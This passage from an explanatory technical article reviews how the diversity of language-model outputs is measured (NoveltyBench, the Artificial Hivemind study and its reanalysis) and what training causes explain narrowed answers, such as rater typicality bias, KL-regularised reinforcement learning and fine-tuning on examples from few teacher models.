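The value *n*ᵢ is 1 if answer *i* starts a new group and 0 if it belongs to an earlier one, and *u*ᵢ is the answer's quality from 1 to 10. Ten different perfect answers score 10. The same perfect answer given ten times scores 2.2, and two different perfect answers followed by eight repeats score 4.0.

These are the averages for the 20 models in the paper, with ten answers per prompt:

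| Model | Developer | Distinct | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Meta | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Google | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Meta | 5.10 | 3.24 |
| Command R7B | Cohere | 3.58 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Google | 3.25 | 3.93 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Google | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 2.88 | 3.27 |
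| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Google | 2.83 | 3.20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | 2.81 | 3.17 |
| Command R+ | Cohere | 2.79 | 3.08 |
| Command R | Cohere | 2.68 | 2.98 |
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | 2.65 | 3.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Google | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 2.04 | 2.67 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Anthropic | 1.94 | 2.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 1.85 | 2.73 |
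| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's utility of 2.36 is about what a model would get for repeating one excellent answer. Smaller models often produced more distinct answers than larger ones from the same family, but there were exceptions. For example, Llama 3.1 405B (405 billion parameters) produced more than Llama 3.3 70B, and GPT-4o produced more than GPT-4o mini.

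The NoveltyBench website lists the same models with the same utility scores, but every distinct score there is exactly 1.00 higher. One of the two counts may have started from zero, though this is a guess. The ranking is the same in both tables, but anyone quoting a distinct score should say which table it comes from.

Eight of the researchers answered the 100 prompts they had written, to provide a human comparison. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars (one of them a 2025 model), whereas all five of the GPT-4o answers printed in the paper recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. Asked for a winner of the Fields Medal, a mathematics prize, they gave seven names, while GPT-4o named Maryam Mirzakhani in four of the five printed answers. Overall, the group's answers were more varied than those of each of the three models compared with it when the models simply answered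 the same prompt repeatedly. All eight people worked or studied at one institution, so the researchers consider this a low estimate of human diversity. However, the comparison is between eight people and one model, and the researchers acknowledge that a single person asked about cars eight times would probably name the same one each time.

The 20 models are now old, and later work has added scores piecemeal. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a test of whether models can produce properly random outputs, reports that Nemotron-3 Super 120B led overall among the models it compared, while Llama 3.2 1B again had the highest distinct score but came near the bottom on utility. *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture* (2026) raised GPT-4o mini's distinct score by 28% without changing the model itself. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026), *NoveltyBench* scores had a weak negative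 correlation (−0.32) with scores on a general knowledge and reasoning test, so abler models tended to vary less in that sample, but not consistently.

The prompts limit what any of these scores can show. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) notes that the prompts are deliberately simple and often get short answers with little room to vary, so it adds longer writing tasks.

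### The Artificial Hivemind study

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) present the best-known evidence that different models also give similar answers. They assembled Infinity-Chat, a set of 26,070 real user queries with no single right answer, and sorted the queries into six broad categories, such as brainstorming, and 17 narrower ones. For the main experiment, they took 100 queries and drew 50 answers to each from every model, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. They collected answers from more than 70 models and focused on 25.

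They then embedded the answers and averaged the cosine similarities between them. When one model answered the same query repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 for 79% of model-query combinations. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on which two models were compared.

A second test pooled the 1,250 answers that the 25 models gave to each query and picked out the 50 most similar to one another. On average, those 50 came from about eight different models. They would all have come from a single model if each model had its own way of answering.

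The study's most quoted example is a prompt asking for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot, the 1,250 answers appeared to form two clumps, which Jiang and colleagues described as "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

Infinity-Chat also includes 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people judging each item. Jiang and colleagues used them to check automatic scores, including those from reward models and from language models acting as judges. The automatic scores agreed less well with people when several answers were about equally good or when people disagreed with each other. *NoveltyBench* takes its quality scores from a reward model, so its utility scores are probably least reliable on prompts where many answers are equally acceptable.

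### The reanalysis

Five Stanford researchers, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined the study with the help of its original team, who shared the answers of 43 models. They also collected new answers from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, asking each for 50 metaphors on each of 12 topics. (Providers had already retired two of the 15 by the time of a follow-up check, which is a good reason to save every sample.)

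#### Two clusters or one favourite

Their first criticism concerns the river and weaver clusters. An embedding has hundreds of dimensions, and a flat plot keeps only the two along which the answers differ most. In the new data, those two dimensions accounted for between 25 and 41% of the variation, depending on the topic and the embedding model. The researchers ran three clustering methods on the full embeddings, and all three found more than two clusters for every topic. Their counts differed widely, from 4 to 41 in the main analysis, so none of the methods gives a trustworthy count of ideas.

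The researchers also checked more directly, without embeddings, by having a language model, Claude Fable 5, read the 750 new metaphors and label what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers contain several metaphors. Among the 2,150 answers from the original team's 43 models, 90.2% included a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving.

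So one metaphor is by far the most common, and the many alternatives are rare. This corrects the description but doesn't make the models look any more varied. The effective number of metaphors in the new data is 6.2, but much of that comes from 132 answers, mostly from five models, that each offer several metaphors. Among answers that use only one, the effective number is 1.86, below the 2 that two equally common metaphors would give. The 6.2 is higher because it also counts variety within individual answers.

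Schaeffer and colleagues also found that "time" was one of the least varied of their 12 topics, and the least varied when they compared answers from the same model. It therefore shows more sameness than most of their topics would.

#### What the similarity should have been

The second criticism matters more because it applies to all the similarity figures. To judge whether a cosine of 0.8 is high or low, one needs to know the *null*, which is the score to expect from answers that are not unusually alike. Jiang and colleagues compared their figures with the similarity of answers to *different* prompts, which is only about 0.1 to 0.2. Competent writers' answers to the same question would score higher than that, because they share a subject, a language and usually a format.

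Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a stricter null baseline, which is the similarity between two answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They identified these pairs by clustering embeddings for 50 prompts and by using a language model's labels for 15.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.7 | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
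| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, different ideas by label | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| All same-prompt pairs reported by Jiang and colleagues | – | 81% | 61% |

If every answer to a prompt expressed a different idea, between a fifth and a third of the pairs would still exceed 0.8. Much of the similarity in the original study therefore comes simply from answering the same question. But a residual effect remains, since the original pairs pass 0.8 between 1.9 and 3.1 times as often as the different-idea pairs do. (The original figures in the table come from min-p sampling, a decoding method that Jiang and colleagues tried as a way to add variety. Whether min-p or rewording the prompt helps is a separate dispute.)

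The stricter null has a weakness too, because models wrote all of its pairs. If models share a style, that style raises the null and makes the remaining effect look smaller. When the researchers compared answers to different prompts, two answers from the same model were hardly more alike than two answers from different models (0.111 against 0.109), but that doesn't rule out a shared style on a single topic.

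The test with the 50 most similar answers also had no null baseline. Those answers came from eight of the 25 models. If a model's identity made no difference to its answers, 50 random draws from the pool would include about 22 models. Eight is between that and one, the count if all 50 answers came from the same model, but nobody has worked out what the count would be for 25 independent, varied writers.

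The new models were at least as repetitive as the old ones by the original measure, with an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that measurement but dispute what it means, because a pool of answers could score 0.8 if it had one dominant idea and a few others, or if it contained only mild rewordings.

#### The revised wording

Jiang and colleagues revised their paper on 6 October 2026, shortly after the reanalysis. Three of the changes concern points that Schaeffer and colleagues had raised.

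| Subject | First version, October 2025 | Revision, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphors about time | "just two primary clusters" | "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection" |
| Similarity across different prompts | the reference point for judging sameness | "not a matched baseline" |
| Remedy | "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level" | training is "another crucial component" |

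The revision narrows some claims but keeps the main one. It limits the claim about clusters to the plot, where it is easier to defend. The paper still names "time is a weaver" as the second theme, although thief metaphors outnumber weaver metaphors in the 43 models' answers. The abstract still describes a "pronounced" effect in which different models give "strikingly similar outputs", and the count of eight models still has no null baseline.

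### Errors to check for

Training can make a model's stories more similar even as their wording becomes more varied. Karouzos and colleagues compared the base version of Olmo 3 with its final reasoning version on prompts for short stories. The distinct n-grams score, which measures variety in wording, rose from 0.23 to 0.80. But the mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, and the Vendi score for 16 stories fell from 6.9 to 2.6. The n-grams score alone would wrongly suggest that training had made the stories far more varied.

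Embeddings are better at this, but Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Tevet and Berant in which embedding similarity was the best automatic measure of varied content and still did worse than human raters. Language models can label ideas directly, but they may be biased towards text that resembles their own. It is reasonable to have people judge a few hundred pairs of answers to the prompts in question and check which automatic measure agrees with them, as *NoveltyBench* did for its classifier.

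**No human baseline.** The river is an ancient metaphor for time, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a model that uses it often might be copying people accurately. They tried to collect human answers to three prompts but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Davey and colleagues compared models' answers with existing human answers. They took 390 prompts in 13 languages, each with about three human answers, from OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They drew 50 answers per prompt from each of 23 open-weight models (models that anyone can download).

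| Source of the two answers | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

These results support both sides of the Hivemind dispute. People's answers to the same prompt score 0.657 for similarity, far above the 0.1 to 0.2 for unrelated prompts, so the original baseline was much too low. But models' answers are more alike than people's, even when comparing answers from different models with answers from different people.

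The same-model figure compares one model answering repeatedly with several people answering once, so it needs more careful interpretation. Davey and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people hear from many others but often consult the same model. That is a good reason to care about the larger gap of 0.200, but it doesn't show that a model is more repetitive than any one person. Comparing different models with different people, which gives a gap of 0.093, is the fairer test of whether models are more alike than humans.

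Length may explain some of the difference, since the models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the people's 585. When the researchers cut every answer to 500 characters, answers from the same model were still more alike than people's, by about the same amount as before, on both measures they tried. They didn't repeat this check for answers from different models, and they tested no proprietary models. The study makes it likely that open models' answers are more alike than people's on everyday prompts, but it doesn't show how large the difference is for the assistants most people use.

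Other comparisons with people have found similar results. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) describes work by Wenger and Kenett, who gave models and people standard creativity tests. The models' answers were much more similar to one another than people's were, even after accounting for how the answers were structured. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compared models' and people's ratings of emotions on a six-point scale. The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.72 with one another but only 0.47 with people's. In that case, matching the human distribution would change which answers are common as well as how many different answers models give.

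**Nonsense can count as variety.** Random strings of characters would score very high on most of these measures. In the data from Davey and colleagues, 245 of the 253 pairs of models were more alike than people were. All eight exceptions involved one of two very small models, Gemma 3 270M or Qwen3 0.6B, which on inspection often produced incoherent text in languages other than English. *NoveltyBench* suggests a milder form of the same problem, since Llama 3.2 1B has the highest distinct score but a utility of only 2.81.

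Wrong answers can also inflate the score. For tasks that a program can check, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance among all the answers and then among only the correct ones. If training removes varied mistakes, the distance among all answers can fall even if the correct answers stay as varied as before. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for only 38% of the lost diversity on a test of short Python programs, but 83% on a test of following precise instructions. A program can't check jokes or stories this way, so someone should read a few randomly chosen samples before trusting a high score.

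## Finding why a model's answers have narrowed

A low diversity score doesn't show what caused it. The raters who compared replies may have preferred familiar text, or the training objective may have turned small differences in reward into large differences in probability. The examples the model learned to imitate may have been narrow. Or training may have removed only wrong answers, in which case the lower score is an improvement.

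The most informative test is to save a copy of the model (a *checkpoint*) after each stage of training, give every checkpoint the same prompts with the same settings, and see at which stage the answers become less varied. Companies rarely publish the checkpoints of commercial models, so most of the evidence about causes comes from open models and small experiments.

Narrow answers aren't by themselves evidence that a model was trained with RLHF. The first widely read account of the problem, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous blogger Janus, described mode collapse in text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that gave nearly the same reply every time to some open questions. Janus blamed RLHF, then corrected the post after learning that OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model but had trained it to imitate good replies.

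Kirk and colleagues later tested RLHF directly in a 2024 study. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) reports that the study found RLHF made summaries less varied, both for a single prompt and across prompts, but made no meaningful difference to variety when models followed general instructions. Knowing the training method therefore does little to explain why answers have narrowed without also knowing the task and the data.

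### Raters who prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the narrowing to a bias in the people who compare replies. Psychologists have found that people like familiar things and trust text that is easy to process, so a rater choosing between two equally good jokes may pick the more conventional one. The paper calls this *typicality bias* and shows that it would narrow a model's answers even if the reward model and the training worked perfectly.

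Their argument starts by splitting the reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* into two parts:

$$r(x,y) = u(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The first part, *u*, is how good the answer really is. In the second, π_ref(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the base model gives the answer, which serves as a measure of how typical it is, and α is the strength of the raters' bias. (The paper adds a noise term, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt and cancels out.)

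RLHF then looks for the distribution π that earns the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The *KL divergence* measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

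Rearranging the terms turns the whole expression into a constant minus β KL(π ‖ π\*), where

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the right-hand side still needs rescaling to add up to one. Since a KL divergence can't be negative, the best possible choice is π = π\*. Putting the two-part reward into this formula produces the factor exp(α log π_ref / β), which equals π_ref raised to the power α/β. Combining it with the π_ref already there gives

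$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{u(x,y)/\beta}$$

The paper writes γ for the exponent 1 + α/β. If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels. Their new probabilities are then the base model's probabilities raised to the power γ and rescaled. Any positive bias makes γ greater than 1, which favours answers that were already common.

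Suppose the base model names hearts, spades, diamonds and clubs with probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, α is 0.2, and β is 0.1. Then γ is 3, so training cubes each probability, which gives 64, 27, 8 and 1% after rescaling. The raters' only preference among the suits was for the more familiar one. For a one-token answer, this training has the same effect as lowering the temperature to one third. For longer answers the effects differ, because the bias sharpens the distribution over complete answers rather than over each token in turn.

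#### The test on real ratings

To test whether raters have such a bias, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each reply's correctness and overall helpfulness separately. They took 6,874 pairs of replies that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, then measured how probable each reply was under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. The more probable replies tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. The fitted α was 0.57 with the first model and 0.65 with the second (both ± 0.07), and chance alone would almost never produce values that large.

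This is good evidence that raters favour typical replies, but weaker evidence that they do so out of bias, because two equally correct replies can still differ in quality. If typical replies are also clearer or better organised, the fitted estimate of bias includes raters' preference for those qualities.

The value of 0.57 can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because the researchers fitted it to the *average* log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. In a 100-token reply, the total is 100 times the average, so the weight on the total is only 0.0057. With β at 0.1, this gives an exponent of 1.06, which is hardly any sharpening, whereas using 0.57 directly would give 6.7. The correct exponent also changes with the length of the reply. In addition, α and β have to be on the same reward scale, but HelpSteer's ratings and the reward in another training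 run usually aren't. The study therefore shows the direction of the effect but not how much of a given model's narrowing it explains.

A developer can repeat the test on its own preference data by checking whether raters choose the more typical of two replies that independent judges consider equally good. If typicality bias is the cause, training should also widen the gaps between the probabilities of equally good answers while keeping their order the same. The formula raises the ratio between two such probabilities to the power γ, so hearts goes from four times as likely as clubs to 64 times. If training has made a rare answer the most likely one, typicality bias can't be the whole explanation. Buying more comparisons from similar raters wouldn't help, because this kind of distortion persists however much preference data there is, as Skobelev and colleagues point out.

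### An objective that magnifies small differences

Even unbiased raters can produce a narrow model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same formula for the optimum and compare two answers:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

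The formula divides the difference in reward by β, so a weak penalty magnifies that difference. Suppose the base model gives two answers equal probability, and one earns a reward of 1.0 while the other earns 0.9.

| β | Higher-scoring answer | Other answer | Chance that the other appears in 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 27% | almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 0.2% |
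| 0.001 | almost 100% | less than 1 in 10⁴³ | practically 0% |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe the last value of β as commonly used. At that setting, a model whose training works exactly as intended will give only one of two answers that a person might find equally good.

The same formula also shows that the optimum gives some probability to every answer the base model could produce, provided its reward is finite, because an exponential is always greater than zero. The optimum can still be highly concentrated. In the table's last row, the second answer keeps a positive probability, but one so small that nobody will ever see that answer. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) adds such a penalty, along with an entropy bonus, mainly to stabilise training, but also discusses it as a way to avoid mode collapse. The penalty does prevent collapse if the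 word means that an answer has become impossible. But most studies of output diversity use it to mean that answers have become concentrated, which the penalty prevents only when β is large compared with the differences in reward.

#### Where small differences in reward come from

Ordinary disagreement between raters is enough to create reward differences between acceptable answers. If 55% of raters prefer answer A and 45% prefer B, the Bradley-Terry model assigns A a reward about 0.20 higher, the logarithm of 0.55/0.45. If the base model gives both answers equal probability, training with a KL penalty coefficient β of 1 reproduces the raters' split of 55 to 45. A β of 0.1 gives 88 to 12, and with a β of 0.01, B appears about once in 500 million answers. Dierking and colleagues similarly argue that pooling ratings can turn a slight majority into a strong preference for the majority's view.

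A lower β can also make rare answers more likely if they earn higher rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example in which one answer earns 0.75 and another earns 1.0, but the base model produces the first about 6.7 times as often. The two are equally likely at a β of about 0.13, with the common answer favoured above that value and the better one below it. Adjusting β therefore can't make a whole set of answers equally likely unless their rewards and base probabilities happen to allow one β to balance them all.

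#### When every correct answer earns the same

In mathematics and code, a program usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one. Two correct answers therefore get the same reward, so the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is the same as in the base model, whatever the value of β. If nine in ten of the base model's correct solutions use algebra and one in ten uses geometry, the ratio at the optimum is still nine to one.

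GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they call a distribution "multimodal" only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. But the imbalance here comes from the base model, and training leaves it in place. "Designed to mode collapse" therefore covers both cases where the objective creates a concentration and cases where it doesn't correct an existing one. The abstract of the version accepted for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, titled *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, limits the claim to common settings, such as a weak penalty or equal rewards.

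In their own experiment with equal rewards, the model's answers narrowed more than the formula predicts. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce a random whole number, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. In all but one of the ordinary training runs, the model ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The optimum would have kept the base model's ratio between 1 and 2, so the training process, rather than the optimum, must have made the model settle on a single number, especially when that number was 2.

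#### How training can overshoot

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe one such route. They study training that maximises average reward with no KL penalty and show that, in a simplified model, the probabilities *p* of answers *i* and *j* change as follows:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

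Here *a* is an answer's *advantage*, its reward minus the current average reward. An answer's push is its advantage times its probability, so the more common of two equally good answers gets the larger push. Suppose answers A and B are both correct and have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and a wrong answer has the remaining 0.2. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.8, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.2. A's push is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and B's is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. A therefore becomes more likely relative to B, which makes its next push even larger relative to B's.

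Sinha and colleagues' equation doesn't quite support their claim that collapse is unavoidable even with equal rewards. If every answer earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the probabilities don't change. If some answers are wrong, the drift towards one correct answer slows as the wrong ones disappear, because the advantage of the correct answers shrinks. A real training run may therefore stop long before one answer takes over. The result also doesn't cover objectives with a KL penalty, which pulls the probabilities back towards those of the base model.

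An older explanation is the direction of the KL penalty. The usual version, called *reverse* KL, weights each answer by the trained model's probability of giving it, so the penalty for dropping a good answer is small. The penalty is much larger under *forward* KL, which weights answers by their probability in the distribution the model is meant to match. Textbooks therefore describe reverse KL as "mode seeking". *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) still gives this as the reason why current reinforcement learning methods are prone to mode collapse.

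GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the textbook contrast applies when the model is too simple to match its target, as when fitting a single bell curve to data with two peaks. A language model is flexible enough to match both peaks with either version of the penalty, so the optimum depends mainly on β, the rewards and the base probabilities. I find this convincing about the optimum, but training rarely reaches it. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) reports that reverse KL can shift probability onto a few of the wanted answers within a few steps, even when the model could represent them all. So the direction of the penalty may still matter when training stops early.

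To test whether the objective is responsible, a developer can score several acceptable answers with the reward model, divide the differences in score by β, and compare the predicted ratios with those in the trained model's samples. A close match suggests that the objective and the rewards caused the narrowing. If the rewards are equal and training hasn't changed the ratios, the imbalance comes from the base model. If the rewards are equal but one answer now dominates, the route training took is the more likely cause, and a different answer may dominate if the run is repeated with a new random seed.

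### The examples a model imitates

Supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model's answers before any rater or reward is involved. The model learns to reproduce the distribution of its training replies, so if those replies are all alike, even a model that has learned them perfectly will give similar answers.

The most detailed evidence comes from Karouzos and colleagues, who studied the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 across 13 checkpoints and 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. They drew 16 answers per prompt. Olmo 3 suits this kind of study because, for several versions, its developers released the model after each training stage. The *Think* version reasons at length before it answers, *Instruct* answers directly, and *RL-Zero* is trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The table shows what share of the base model's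 variety in meaning each stage removed or restored, measured by mean embedding distance.

| Version | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The changes are in percentage points of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks. The Vendi score, which measures the effective number of different answers among the 16, fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished assistants. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it fell to 1.3.

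Think lost most of its variety at the imitation stage. Its roughly 2.3 million training examples came from only two "teacher" models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and Karouzos and colleagues suggest this is why its answers narrowed so sharply. Instruct trained on a broader mixture, including replies from several versions of GPT, and lost less variety at that stage.

That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers. Instruct's imitation stage started from the Think model whose answers had already narrowed, and this stage recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety. Its data also left out the reasoning and added tasks such as calling software functions. Any of these differences could have contributed. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of the same base model on the same prompts, one with replies from two teachers and the other with replies from ten.

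The table could also mislead readers who want to attribute the narrowing to a single stage. DPO removed 23 points from Instruct but only 4 from Think, probably because Think's answers had little variety left. When the preferred and rejected replies are already similar, DPO has little difference to learn from. A small loss at a late stage therefore doesn't prove that the stage is harmless, and the same preference data might narrow a more varied model considerably.

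RL-Zero kept most of its variety even though its developers used no KL penalty. This counts against the idea that maximising reward quickly leads to collapse in practice, at least on tasks that mostly lie outside the reward. Some signs of collapse do appear on tasks that the reward covers. The RL-Zero version trained on code kept 88% of the base model's variety overall, against 99% for the version trained to follow instructions. In Instruct, reinforcement learning alone removed 37% of the base model's variety on GSM8K.

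RL-Zero also learned less. It solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first try, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Judges preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time, while they preferred those of Think and Instruct more than 97% of the time. Some of the variety RL-Zero kept is the base model's unreliability.

#### Ruling out the format

A model might also give similar answers because of the format it must answer in. Long reasoning before each answer could lead every sample to the same conclusion. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning section, so that the Think models had to answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and by 32% on a test of writing short programs, but the answers hardly became more varied. On one instruction-following test, the embedding distance rose by 0.025, compared with a total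 loss of 0.153 since the base model. On stories, it rose by 0.046, compared with a loss of 0.34.

So the reasoning format explains very little of the narrowing in the final answers, though the experiment puts the models in a situation they weren't trained for and doesn't measure whether the reasoning itself takes different paths. Another possible cause is the *chat template*, the fixed layout of markers that separates the user's words from the model's. Yun and colleagues found in earlier work that it reduces variety. A developer can check this easily by sampling the same model with and without the template.

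#### Narrowing beyond the training examples

Training examples that don't resemble a prompt can still narrow a model's answers to it, so a search for the cause has to include them. When Dierking and colleagues trained models to favour one side of everyday dilemmas, they left out every question about work and family, yet the models came to favour the same side on those topics too. The training used only multiple-choice questions, but the models showed the same preference when they answered in their own words. This happened whether they were trained with imitation, DPO or RLHF.

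In some of these runs the base model had leaned towards the opposite side at first, and training reversed it. Sharpening the base model's favourites can't do that, so the one-sided examples must have caused the change. With RLHF and DPO, the models also became harder to steer towards the other side as the researchers weakened the penalty for leaving the base model. (The paper's β is the inverse of the one used here, so there a larger β means a weaker penalty.)

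In a study published at ICLR in 2025, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran compared models' answers with human-written material on the same task. They call the narrowing they found *generative monoculture*. For example, models wrote mostly positive reviews of books that had divided human reviewers. The researchers concluded that the narrowing probably comes from post-training. They also found a benefit, which was that models wrote efficient code more often than expected from the human-written material.

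In a NAACL paper on *conceptual diversity*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu tested whether people simulated by a language model differ from one another as much as real people do, for example in the colours they associate with words. No model matched human diversity, and models with preference training generally varied less than similar models with only instruction training. This suggests that the preference stage reduces variety, whereas Think lost most of its variety earlier. Both findings can be right, because developers use different data and their models have different amounts of variety left when each stage begins.

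### Losing wrong answers

If training makes a model name Paris as the capital of France 100% of the time instead of 40%, the effective number of answers falls, but only wrong answers are lost. A developer should therefore find out how much of the lost variety consisted of mistakes before looking for a harmful cause.

When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, the share of the loss that was real narrowing depended heavily on the task. It was under 10% on HumanEval, the program-writing test on which accuracy fell by 32%, 38% for short Python programs, between 57 and 64% on mathematics, and 83% for precise instructions.

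On GSM8K, about 8.5 of the base model's 16 answers were correct, and those had an effective number of 1.7. The finished models got about 15 right, with an effective number between 1.3 and 1.6. Even the base model's correct answers had little variety to lose. The HumanEval result depends on the measure, since a comparison of program structure found that Think's correct solutions were still alike.

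For stories and opinions, a developer can have people discard the bad answers from both models and then compare the variety of the rest. Without that step, a drop in the variety score could mean that the model gives fewer bad answers or that it has lost good ideas.

### Models that vary too much

Skobelev and colleagues compared four small models with human data and found both too little variety and too much, although the search for causes usually starts by assuming that the model is too narrow. They divided the model's collision probability by that of people. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as the people, 2 means it has half as many effective answers, and anything below 1 means it varies too much.

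Each model answered questions from three large surveys of public opinion and values as if it belonged to a particular demographic group. Three models were too narrow, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, had a ratio close to 1. On programming problems, the two models from Google's Gemma family were too narrow and the two Qwen models were too varied, with median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64 overall. That comparison included any model program that Python could parse, even if it was wrong, but only human programs that passed the tests, so some of the extra variety may come from mistakes.

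The researchers' explanation is that a model fitted to limited data gets the probabilities wrong, and those errors can push either way. They split the expected difference between the model's and the population's chance of a match into three terms:

$$\mathbb{E}[C(q)] - C(p) = \text{variance} + \lVert b \rVert^2 + 2\,p \cdot b$$

Here *p* is the population's distribution, *q* the model's, *C* the collision probability, and *b* the model's average error for each answer over many training runs. The variance and the squared error can only make the model look narrower. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, and two training runs give 60 to 40 and 40 to 60. The runs are right on average, but within each run two sampled answers match 52% of the time instead of 50%. The last term can have either sign. If people split 90 to 10 and a partly trained model gives 70 to 30, its answers match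 58% of the time instead of 82%, so they are too varied.

The difference also has an upper limit:

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

If the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's is 0.01, the chance that two model answers match can differ from the chance that two human answers match by at most 10 percentage points. As the divergence approaches zero, the variety of the model's answers must approach that of human answers.

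In the survey experiments, fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 human answers brought every model's median ratio within 10% of 1. Fine-tuning on fewer answers could move the ratio further from 1. Qwen3.5-2B's ratio started near 1, but early fine-tuning on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, raised it to 2.22 before more data brought it back down.

A developer who sees a model narrow after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples should therefore train on more examples from the same source before blaming the method. If the ratio moves towards 1, the cause was too little data. If it doesn't change, the examples or the objective are more likely causes. But the ratio doesn't measure whether the model gives the right answers. If people choose four options with probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10% and a model chooses the same options with probabilities of 10, 20, 30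 and 40%, the ratio is 1 even though the model's most common choice is the people's least common.

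## Changing variety by decoding settings and prompts

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change how varied its answers are. Changing a decoding setting takes the least compute, because it adds no text for the model to write. Rewording the prompt takes almost as little. Asking for several answers in order to use one takes several times as much, and some methods also need extra reasoning or a separate step that classifies the prompt. It makes sense to try the options in that order and measure the results after each change, because the methods that take more compute don't always do better.

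### Temperature and top-p on a narrowed model

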